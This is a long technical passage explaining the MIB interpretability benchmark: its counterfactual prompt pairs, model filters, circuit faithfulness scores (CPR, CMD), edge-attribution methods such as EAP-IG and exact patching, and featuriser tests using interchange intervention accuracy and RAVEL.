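Pairing the original prompt with the new-letters version isolates the effect of the letter. Pink is still the fourth option, so a component that only tracks the right option's position has the same value on both prompts, and patching it has no effect. The value of a component that carries the letter changes from D to L.

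Pairing the original with the answer-moved version tests for position, but less cleanly, because the right option moves from fourth to third and its letter also changes from D to C. A patch that changes the answer could have affected either the position or the letter. If patching the same component has no effect when only the letters change, that component probably carries the position.

The version with both changes can separate position from letter in one test. If a patch transfers the position, the model should pick the third option in the original list and answer C. If the patch transfers the letter, the model should answer F. Mueller and colleagues use such pairs to check whether a featuriser has separated them.

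MIB also has versions that replace the salmon with a banana, or pink with yellow. The right answer is still D, so these versions can show whether a component depends on the subject of the question. They don't work with MIB's logit difference, though, because it would compare D with itself. ARC has no such versions because its questions vary too much for one template to swap a noun in each. For ARC, MIB changes only the letters and order of the options.

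### Why everyone needs the same pairs

An experiment on addition shows how a poor choice of pair can produce a false finding. Mueller and colleagues were looking for the carried digit. In 17 + 75 = 92, the units add to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens. Their counterfactual was 11 + 71 = 82, which has the same tens digits but no carry. If a patch removes the carry from the original sum, the model should answer 82.

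But 82 is also the answer to the counterfactual, so a patch that copies the tens digit of that answer would also turn 92 into 82, without changing the carry. With pairs like this, parts of Llama's middle layers seemed to hold the carried digit.

Pairs of unrelated sums distinguish the two explanations. If the original is 17 + 25 = 42 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry should give 32, while copying the tens digit should give 72. When the researchers used random pairs, the apparent carry signal disappeared, so they concluded that the earlier result had probably come from the tens digit of the answer.

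Two groups that pair the same addition prompts with different counterfactuals could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same model. MIB prevents this by publishing the counterfactuals for each public item and using the same pairing for every entrant. A fixed pairing can still be poor, but it then affects every entrant, and other researchers can see the problem.

The mixture of prompts can also affect which circuit a method finds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used EAP-IG on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of connections. A circuit found on an even mixture of two tasks reproduced the model's behaviour on both, but a circuit found on either task alone did not. A benchmark that combines two tasks in one dataset may therefore reward a different circuit than a benchmark that keeps them separate.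 MIB gives addition and subtraction separate training sets and averages the two scores.

### Answers that fit in one token

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, and each model family has its own. The logit difference compares two possible next tokens, so it works best when each answer is a single token. If a name took two tokens in one prompt and one in the other, every later token would also shift by one place, and the activations at those positions would no longer correspond.

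Mueller and colleagues put each name into "I am ...", tokenised the result for each of their models, and kept only the names that were a single token in all of them. This partly explains why the set consists of common English first names. It also means that a good IOI score is no evidence about how a model handles longer or rarer names.

Numbers caused more trouble because the models tokenize them differently. Llama and GPT-2 treat an answer such as 91 as one token, but Gemma and Qwen split it into 9 and 1, so the next token is only the first digit. If the right answers to the original and counterfactual prompts were 91 and 95, both would begin with 9 and the logit difference would be zero. Mueller and colleagues therefore report no circuit scores for Gemma or Qwen on arithmetic. They could still measure the models' accuracy by letting each model generate as many tokens as the answer has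 digits.

### Models that can do the task

MIB also leaves out models that do a task badly. Arad and colleagues say a model needs at least 75% accuracy to be included. The table shows how often each model answered the public test items correctly, taking its most probable next token as the answer, or its most probable tokens when a number is split into several. A tick means MIB reports circuit scores for that model and task.

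| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easier | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% ✓ | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% ✓ | 100% ✓ | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% ✓ | 100% ✓ | 65% | 43% | 79% ✓ | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% ✓ | 92% ✓ | 96% ✓ | 88% ✓ | 93% ✓ | 79% ✓ |

Only half of the 24 combinations have circuit scores. GPT-2 small, the most studied of the four models, is used in one task. Qwen narrowly fails to meet the rule on the easier ARC questions.

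Llama has a circuit score on IOI even though its 71% accuracy there doesn't meet the 75% rule. The accuracy in the table counts an answer as wrong if any other word is more probable than the right name. When Mueller and colleagues compared only the two names, Llama gave the right one a higher probability in 100% of cases. That comparison is closer to what the circuit score measures, so including Llama is reasonable. But whether a model meets the 75% rule then depends on how a benchmark counts a right answer.

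Under the more lenient count, GPT-2 small's accuracy on multiple choice rises from 6% to 30%, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four letters. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which takes its IOI and multiple-choice prompts from MIB, omits GPT-2 small from multiple choice because the model has no circuit for the task.

The model has to answer the counterfactual prompts correctly as well as the originals. Qwen answers all the original colour questions correctly but only 52% of the versions with new letters, and Gemma drops from 100% to 70%. For tests of featurisers, Mueller and colleagues discard an item if the model gets the original or any of the counterfactuals wrong. With new letters, this rule would remove about half of Qwen's 50 test items.

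These filters make the results easier to interpret, but they limit a benchmark to what its models do well. Someone who wants to know why a model makes a particular mistake can't tell from MIB's scores which method would help. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the featuriser tests to cover failures.

### Automating the pairs

MIB's pairs took careful work on a few tasks. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (July 2026) called this work "the practical bottleneck" that has largely confined circuit discovery to the standard tasks. They don't measure how long it takes, and they have a tool to promote, but MIB's difficulty in rewriting ARC questions is consistent with their claim.

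The software library CircuitKIT builds pairs from a spreadsheet or another structured dataset. For example, each row might contain a country, its capital, a second country and that country's capital.

1. The user writes a template for the original prompt, such as "The capital of {country} is", and a similar one for the counterfactual, with the second country. Two more templates give the right answers.
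2. CircuitKIT fills in the templates for every row.
3. It tokenises both prompts and, by default, discards the pair if they differ in length. The user can choose to pad the shorter prompt instead.
4. It passes the remaining pairs to a discovery method such as EAP-IG.

Step 3 is necessary because methods in the EAP family subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. Without this step, the methods might compare the activations of unrelated words.

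CircuitKIT can also import a dataset from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, and identify which columns hold the questions and answers. Before the user spends computing time on the dataset, the library checks, among other things, that each answer is a single token, that no pairs are duplicated, and that the model already answers well enough. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red.

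If the user has no counterfactuals, CircuitKIT can write them. It can replace a person or place with another of the same type, swap a word for another of the same grammatical class, or reverse who did what to whom. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, but these changes preserve the answer, so Seth and colleagues reserve them for testing whether a circuit is robust. The library also includes two discovery methods that need no counterfactuals.

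Seth and colleagues tested the template route on Qwen2.5 1.5B with 334 rows of harmless and harmful requests. Each original prompt contained a harmful request, and its counterfactual contained a harmless one. CircuitKIT kept 265 pairs and discarded the rest, about a fifth, because their lengths didn't match. Nobody had to write code for the pairing. However, the dataset already contained both kinds of request, so the test provides no evidence about counterfactuals that the library generates itself. Unless the two requests in each row are closely matched, they may also differ in topic, and the circuit could partly reflect that difference.

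Seth and colleagues say that automatic rewriting may find nothing to change in prompts about safety or prompts for chat models, and they recommend that users supply their own counterfactuals for these. They have not yet confirmed that the automatic pairs are informative on several well-known datasets, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some behaviours have no obvious counterfactual, which is why the instruction-following task, one of CircuitKIT's 16 built-in tasks, is available only for evaluation. The library speeds up filling in and checking pairs, but a person still has to decide what each pair should isolate.

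### How current the models are

MIB's models range from about 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in GPT-2 small to 8 billion in Llama. Mueller and colleagues wanted models of varied sizes, families and abilities, and they warn that GPT-2 small may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models trained on more data.

Much of the work in 2026 still uses models of this size. *S^3martCirc* (September 2026), a discovery method, uses IOI as one of its two tasks and tests on GPT-2 because researchers already understand that model well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reuses IOI, MIB's colour questions and ARC on newer models with only 1 to 4 billion parameters.

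*CircuitProbe* (2026) covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, including small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The paper studies one method and is not a shared benchmark. Its reference answers come from experiments on blocks of layers rather than on individual heads. AuditBench, which is shared, uses a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but does not score circuits.

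Outside researchers generally can't patch the most capable commercial models, because the developers don't release the weights. The task format is also an obstacle, since MIB's tasks test the next token after a short prompt, while a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer. Two such chains will rarely have the same length, so their positions won't line up for patching. *CircuitProbe* avoids the problem by checking whether the expected answer appears anywhere in the text. A circuit benchmark for reasoning models would therefore need new kinds of prompts and scores as well as larger models.

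Researchers can also compare fewer methods on larger models. Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so they have exact results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen, the two smallest models. Even on GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues needed 55 minutes to run and evaluate ACDC on IOI, compared with less than a minute and a half for EAP-IG.

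Using only small models is risky too, because the method that does best on a small model can do much worse than another on a larger one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02 on MIB's measure of distance from the full model's behaviour, where lower is better, and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.03. In Qwen, which is about four times as large, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap.

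## Scoring circuits

MIB scores a circuit by its faithfulness and a discovery method by the faithfulness of the circuits it finds at many sizes.

### Faithfulness as a formula

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe how each component's input is computed when researchers test a circuit with counterfactual activations. The input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, taken from the current run for edges in the circuit and from the counterfactual run for edges outside it. If the circuit includes every edge, this is an ordinary run on the original prompt, and if it includes none, it is the same as a run on the counterfactual.

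These two extremes fix the scale on which MIB places a circuit:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The full model |
| C | The circuit |
| ∅ | The empty circuit, in which every edge carries counterfactual activations |
| m | The logit difference between the right answer and the competing one |
| f | Faithfulness: 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one, 1 if it matches the full model |

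Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, the empty circuit's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. The circuit has recovered 80% of the logit difference that the counterfactual activations removed, which doesn't mean it answers 80% of prompts correctly.

The zero point depends on the counterfactual. If the counterfactual sentence correctly ends with the other name, the empty circuit may have a logit difference of −3.5. A circuit with no preference between the names then scores f = (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5, even though it can't do the task. Faithfulness can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, as it did when Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit.

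### From one circuit to a method

A faithfulness score applies to a single circuit, but most discovery methods can return circuits of any size. Keeping more edges usually makes a circuit more faithful but harder to understand. Keeping all of them gives the full model, which has f = 1 but explains nothing. If one method reaches 0.90 with 1% of the edges and another reaches 0.95 with 10%, neither is clearly better. Comparing methods at one fixed size might also rank them differently than comparing them at another.

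MIB therefore tests each method at nine sizes, with circuits that keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. In the 2025 competition, Arad and colleagues accepted either nine finished circuits or one file with an importance score for every edge. If a team uploaded scores, the organisers took the highest-scoring edges at each size.

Plotting f against size gives a curve for each method. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers who look for a faithful circuit may want either the parts responsible for doing the task well or the smallest set of parts that replicates the model's behaviour, including its failures. They turned the curve into a separate score for each aim. C_k below is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model.

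| Score | Formula | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) | ∫ f(C_k) dk from 0 to 1, the area under the curve | The higher the better |
| Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) | ∫ \|1 − f(C_k)\| dk from 0 to 1, the area between the curve and 1 | 0 |

An invented example with only three sizes shows how the scores can disagree.

| Share of edges kept | Method A: f | Method A: distance from 1 | Method B: f | Method B: distance from 1 |
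|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The trapezoidal rule estimates an area by multiplying each interval's width by the average of the heights at its two ends. The intervals here are 0.4 and 0.5 wide.

- CPR of A: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.86
- CPR of B: 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.12
- CMD of A: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.0 = 0.04
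- CMD of B: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.22

B scores better than A on CPR but worse on CMD. At the smallest size, B overshoots the full model by 0.2 and A falls short by the same amount. These differences count equally in CMD, but overshooting raises B's CPR score.

CPR suits researchers who want to find the components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD suits those who want to explain the model's behaviour. Arad and colleagues add that this includes unwanted behaviour. A safety researcher studying a model's bias, for example, would have little use for a circuit more biased than the model itself.

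### What a CPR above 1 means

A CPR above 1 means that, averaged over all circuit sizes, the circuits' outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the full model's do. This happens when the circuits leave out parts that make the right answer less likely, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI task.

In MIB's results, the overshoot is often large. On IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These two scores must come from different series of circuits, because a curve that averages 3.20 is at least 2.20 away from 1 on average, so its CMD would be at least 2.20.

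The same edge scores can produce both a circuit that performs well and one that matches the model. Discovery methods usually give an edge a positive score if it supports the right answer and a negative score if it works against it. As Hanna and colleagues point out, keeping the edges with the highest scores makes a circuit that performs better, but it discards edges that matter because of their negative effect. Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores keeps both kinds. A method's CPR and CMD can therefore describe two different circuits selected using the same scores, and the one with the high CPR may not be the one that matches the model.

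*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which uses MIB, argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying the components that work against the right answer. The large scores of these components put them into a method's circuits, which lowers f and raises CMD. This can happen in small circuits, where the negative components may enter before the positive ones that outweigh them. But such a circuit misrepresents the full model, which still ranks the right answer higher, so the penalty seems fair for CMD's purpose. The objection is stronger against the rule that picks edges by the size of their scores alone, because a method with accurate edge scores can still do worse than one whose errors happen to balance better.

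### Large circuits dominate the area

CPR and CMD are areas, so each circuit size counts in proportion to the width of the interval around it. Sizes from 20% to 100% of the model get four fifths of the weight, and sizes below 2% get a fiftieth.

This matters because people can only study small circuits. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that kept 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. A method could find circuits that do nothing (f = 0) at every size up to 2% of edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03 by the trapezoidal rule, the same as several leading methods score on IOI in GPT-2 small. A CMD of 0.03 is therefore good evidence about a method's medium and large circuits, but almost no evidence about its smallest ones.

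*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) deals with this by reporting two figures from the same curve, the area and the smallest tested size at which f reaches a target of 85% or more. It treats only the second as the size of a faithful circuit. For choosing a method whose circuits will be read, that figure, or f at each size, is a better first check than CMD. Even at a fixed size, the worse of two circuits can have the higher faithfulness score, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found.

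### One measure of size for nodes and edges

Some methods keep or drop whole components, some single edges, and some single dimensions of a component's output. To put them all on the same horizontal axis, MIB measures size with a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over every edge (u, v) in the circuit

Here component u sends to component v, N_u is the set of dimensions in u's output, and N_C is the set of dimensions the circuit keeps. The fraction is the share of u's output dimensions that the circuit keeps, so an edge counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of them and as a half if it keeps half. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. MIB divides the total by the number of possible edges to get a percentage.

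Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each attention head as having three separate inputs. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, has 76 outgoing edges, of which 72 go to the 24 heads in the last two layers, three go to MLP blocks and one goes to the final output.

| What the circuit keeps | Weighted edge count |
|---|---|
| One edge from head 9.9 to the output | 1 |
| A quarter of head 9.9's 768 output dimensions, on all its edges | 19 |
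| Head 9.9 as a whole component | 76 |
| A whole head in the first layer | 409 |

MIB's smallest circuits are allowed to keep 0.1% of the model's edges, or 32 edges. A method that selects whole components can't include even head 9.9, because all of the head's edges would exceed that limit, while a method that selects individual edges can keep just the connection that matters. Counting edges is fair if the aim is to identify exactly where information flows, but a method that picks the right heads can still score badly.

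On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching (described below) has a CPR of 1.20 when it scores edges and 0.28 when it scores whole components. But scoring components doesn't always give a lower CPR. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87 when it scores components, against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs, which scores edges.

### How the methods score an edge

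Exact edge patching runs the activation patching experiment on one edge at a time. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that this takes one forward pass per edge, so GPT-2 small needs more than 32,000 passes for each pair of prompts.

Attribution patching estimates all those changes from three runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as if its output changed in a straight line whenever an activation changes. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the slopes, meaning how fast the result changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect of patching the edge from u to v is

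(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v m

where z_u is the sender's output on the original prompt, z′_u is its output on the counterfactual, and ∇_v m is the slope of the logit difference with respect to v's input on the original prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to every edge and keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

EAP's linear approximation can miss an edge that matters. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the counterfactual. The logit difference stays flat as the number rises from 2 to 3, then falls by 0.9 for each further unit. Exact patching measures a drop of 1.8. EAP multiplies the change in the number, 3, by the slope at 2, which is 0, so it estimates no effect and ranks the edge as useless.

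Integrated gradients (IG) reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues, who first combined IG with EAP, found that five points were enough.

| Point | Value on the edge | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 3.8 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average slope is −0.54, so the estimate is 3 × −0.54 = −1.62, close to the true −1.8. MIB tests two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' token vectors and runs the rest of the model on the result. EAP-IG-activations blends the components' outputs instead, which takes longer because the amount of computation grows with the number of layers.

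IG also makes KL divergence usable as the measure of change. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so its slope on the original prompt is zero for every edge and plain EAP cannot rank the edges. IG avoids this problem by measuring the slope at blended inputs.

Mask-learning methods choose edges together instead of scoring each by itself. MIB's example is uniform gradient sampling, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced. The number of possible circuits is far too large to search, since every added edge doubles it, so the method learns a probability of keeping each edge:

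1. Draw a random set of edges to keep, according to the current probabilities.
2. For an edge under test, mix its original activation with a replacement in a random proportion between 0 and 1.
3. Measure how the error would change if that proportion changed. Averaged over many draws, this estimates the effect of removing the edge completely while other edges come and go.
4. Raise the probability of edges whose removal does harm, and lower the others.

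The random proportions address a fault in a simpler approach, which learns a fixed strength for every edge. That approach tends to leave edges at partial strength, so it is unclear whether they belong to the circuit.

The information flow routes method (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) needs no counterfactual. It works backwards from the output, measures how much of each component's incoming vector arrived along each edge, and keeps the edges that supply a large part of it. This takes one forward pass, but an edge can supply much of the vector without affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John".

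### MIB's baseline results

Mueller and colleagues ran these methods in 2025 as baselines for later entrants. They also scored random circuits as a control, averaging the scores over three seeds. The table shows some of the results. The second column gives AUROC on the InterpBench-style model, where 1 is best, and the other columns give CMD, where 0 is best. "EAP, averages" is EAP with average activations instead of counterfactual ones.

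| Method | Built-in circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easier, Llama | ARC harder, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
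| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The random scores are close to 0.75, the CMD that a useless method would get if f stayed at 0 until the circuit held half the model and then rose in a straight line to 1. Random circuits evidently recover almost none of the behaviour even when they keep half of the edges, and all the EAP scores are far better than chance.

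A random control can be stricter than this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets. Comparing circuits with random sets of equal size also shows whether the small circuits do better than chance, which an average over all sizes can hide.

Mueller and colleagues concluded that attribution methods and learned masks find circuits best, and that IG improves on plain attribution, though the benefit of IG varies by task. On IOI in Qwen, EAP-IG-inputs cuts the distance from 0.15 to 0.02, but plain EAP does as well or better on Llama's multiple-choice and ARC questions. Researchers had studied these tasks least, so IG's advantage may partly reflect its development on more familiar ones.

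Counterfactual activations do better than averages in every CMD column, and by a wide margin on IOI in GPT-2. Part of that advantage comes from the test, because MIB always fills the edges outside the circuit with counterfactual activations, which favors methods that use the same replacement in their search. On the built-in circuit, where the score depends only on which edges rank highest, averages do slightly better (0.78 against 0.73).

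Researchers can add a method to MIB without rerunning the old ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced IG with another attribution rule, RelP, in MIB's code, ran RelP on Llama with three seeds, and took the existing methods' scores from MIB.

### Exact patching and the built-in circuit

For the model with a built-in circuit, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

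Exact edge patching has nearly the best CMD of any baseline on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the built-in circuit is surprisingly low, at 0.28, below the 0.44 of the random rankings. Reversing its ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.72, about level with EAP.

The two scores come from different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other or show that the same circuit is both faithful and wrong. But exact patching measures what EAP only estimates, so one would expect it to do at least as well as EAP in both models.

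Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which would make its edge scores noisier. This is a weak explanation for 0.28, because noise should pull a ranking towards 0.5 rather than below it, and the built-in model is small enough that exact patching should be practical.

Hanna and colleagues suggest that another reason exact scores can disappoint is that exact patching rates each edge independently. If two edges can substitute for each other, both would get low scores even though the model needs one of them. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, circuits from exact patching were sometimes, but not always, more faithful than those from EAP and EAP-IG. A competition entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), adds that patching an edge alters every path through the model that uses it, so the measured effect may mix useful and useless paths.

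Both arguments also apply to EAP, which rates edges one at a time and scored 0.73. They therefore don't explain why EAP's estimates of edge effects do better than direct measurements of them.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found a similar puzzle earlier, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They compared EAP with ACDC, which uses exact patches, on three tasks with published circuits, and EAP recovered the published edges better on two of them. Yet when they checked EAP's estimates against exact patching on Docstring, the agreement was poor, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). EAP's success therefore didn't come from accurate estimates, and Syed and colleagues called the result surprising. Mistakes in the published circuits could partly explain it, but that explanation is much weaker when the circuit is built into the model.

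Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on their 16 InterpBench models, where ACDC clearly beat EAP, so exact patches can find a built-in circuit. But ACDC leaves each rejected edge out while it tests the remaining ones, so once it has removed one of two redundant edges, the other shows its full effect. Exact edge patching tests every edge in an otherwise intact model. Redundancy could therefore explain why exact edge patching does worse than ACDC, but not why it does worse than EAP or chance.

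One possible cause is that InterpBench training patches whole components but never single edges. A spare head could send signals along two edges whose effects cancel, and training would not remove them because patching the whole head changes nothing. Exact patching breaks one edge at a time, so it would find a large effect for each and rank both above real circuit edges. EAP relies on slopes, so it might miss these effects if they appear only when an activation changes a lot. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by patching each spare head's edges separately and then together.

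The 0.28 also comes from a single model. Gupta and colleagues needed 16 models to separate some of their methods, and the random rankings in MIB average 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so chance can move this score noticeably. Running exact patching on all the InterpBench models with the full number of examples, and reporting CMD and AUROC for each, would show whether the method fails on built-in circuits in general. On present evidence, a researcher with a small model and enough computing time has no strong reason to avoid exact patching, but should compare its circuits with those from EAP-IG before trusting either.

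## Scoring features and concepts

MIB's other track scores featurisers. Each submission names a causal variable and the features of a hidden vector that supposedly carry it.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Mueller and colleagues write their proposed account of each task as a causal model, a short program with a named variable for each step. For two-digit addition, the program adds the units digits, sets the carry to 1 if their sum is at least ten and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the tens digits. To test the features proposed to represent the carry, they change the carry in the program and those features in the network, then compare the two answers.

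Suppose the original is 17 + 25 = 42 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47 = 77.

1. Run the program on the counterfactual. The units add to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the program on the original, but force the carry from 1 to 0. The answer changes from 42 to 32.
3. Run the network on the counterfactual, rewrite the hidden vector at the chosen layer and token as features, and save the ones that supposedly hold the carry.
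4. Run the network on the original, overwrite those features with the saved values, turn the features back into a hidden vector, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Count a match if the network also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that match:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ [ H(b; X ← c) = N(b; F ← c) ], summed over all pairs (b, c) in the dataset D

H is the program, N is the network, b is the original and c is the counterfactual. X ← c means the variable X takes the value it has on c, and F ← c means the same for the features F. The square bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to four pairs, with invented answers for the network.

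| Original | Counterfactual | Program's answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 32 | Yes |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 38 + 46 = 84 | 42 | 42 | Yes |
| 31 + 24 = 55 | 38 + 46 = 84 | 65 | 55 | No |
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 | Yes |

Three of the four pairs match, so IIA is 75%. In the second row, the result should not change, because both sums have a carry.

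Pairs like the one in the last row produced a false carry signal in Llama, because a patch that copies the counterfactual's whole answer also gives 82. Half of MIB's addition pairs are like this and half are random. A patch that does nothing would match about half of the random pairs, where the carry happens to be the same in both sums, and score about 25% overall. A patch that copies the whole answer would match nearly every pair like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 but almost no random pairs, and score about 50%. An IIA below 50% on this task is therefore not evidence that a method has found the carry.

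### Five ways to choose the features

Mueller and colleagues compared five baselines.

- **Whole vector.** Replace the entire hidden vector, without separating anything.
- **Raw dimensions.** Learn a mask that selects which dimensions of the vector to replace.
- **Principal components.** Rotate the vector into the directions along which activations vary most, then learn a mask over those.
- **SAE features.** Rewrite the vector with a publicly available SAE, then learn a mask over its features.
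- **DAS.** Learn the directions themselves.

Training adjusts the masks and the DAS directions so that the network's answers match the program's as often as possible. The researchers tried each method at every layer, usually at two tokens, such as the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. Each cell gives the average IIA over all layers, with the IIA for the best layer in brackets. The two variables for the multiple-choice colour questions are the option's position and the answer letter.

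| Method | Option's position, Llama | Answer letter, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | City's continent, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Raw dimensions | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
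| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

Across MIB's tasks, DAS has the best average in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and variable, all except the carry variable in Gemma. SAE features average 1 to 14 percentage points below raw dimensions in all 16 combinations where Mueller and colleagues tested both. At the best layer, SAE features score one percentage point above raw dimensions in three of the 16.

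The answer letter is a poor test of a featuriser, because replacing the whole vector already scores 100% at the best layer. Late in the network, the last token's vector contains the finished answer, so copying all of it copies the letter. The option's position separates the methods better, at least in Llama. In Qwen, replacing the whole vector scores 99% for position at its best layer, so DAS adds almost nothing for someone who needs just one good location. Only the averages differ much (78% for DAS and 49% for the whole vector).

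The carry results are weak. Every score for Gemma lies between 29% and 44%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as no better than chance. In Llama, DAS reaches 65% at its best layer, which they consider only a faint sign of success. They suspect the models differ because only Llama represents a two-digit number as one token. Scores may also be low because the models add without computing a carry, or because they store it in a non-linear form that these featurisers can't isolate. A low IIA could therefore mean either that the featuriser is bad or that the account of the task is wrong.

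For IOI, the program predicts a logit difference instead of a word, so MIB measures the squared error between the program's prediction and the network's result. The features come from the four heads in GPT-2 small that send the subject's name and position to the name movers. For the name, DAS has an error of 2.08, compared with 2.35 for raw dimensions and 2.82 for whole heads. For the position, its error is only slightly lower than that of raw dimensions, at 2.20 compared with 2.22. Mueller and colleagues could partly separate the two signals even with whole heads, by assigning head 8.10 to the name and the other three to the position.

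### Changing one fact about a city

MIB takes its questions about cities from an earlier benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", takes the features that supposedly encode the continent, and inserts them while the model processes a prompt about Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

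RAVEL measures the two requirements separately and averages them.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cause | How often the chosen attribute changes to the other entity's value |
| Isolation | How often the remaining attributes stay the same |
| Disentanglement | (Cause + Isolation) / 2 |

Isolation matters because a method can get a high Cause score just by replacing more of the vector. When Huang and colleagues varied the number of dimensions a method could use, larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Isolation.

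The full dataset covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One split holds out some entities for testing, and another holds out some prompt wordings. Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B and reported results from each method's best layer. The table gives disentanglement scores as percentages.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
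|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Raw dimensions with a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, also trained for Isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
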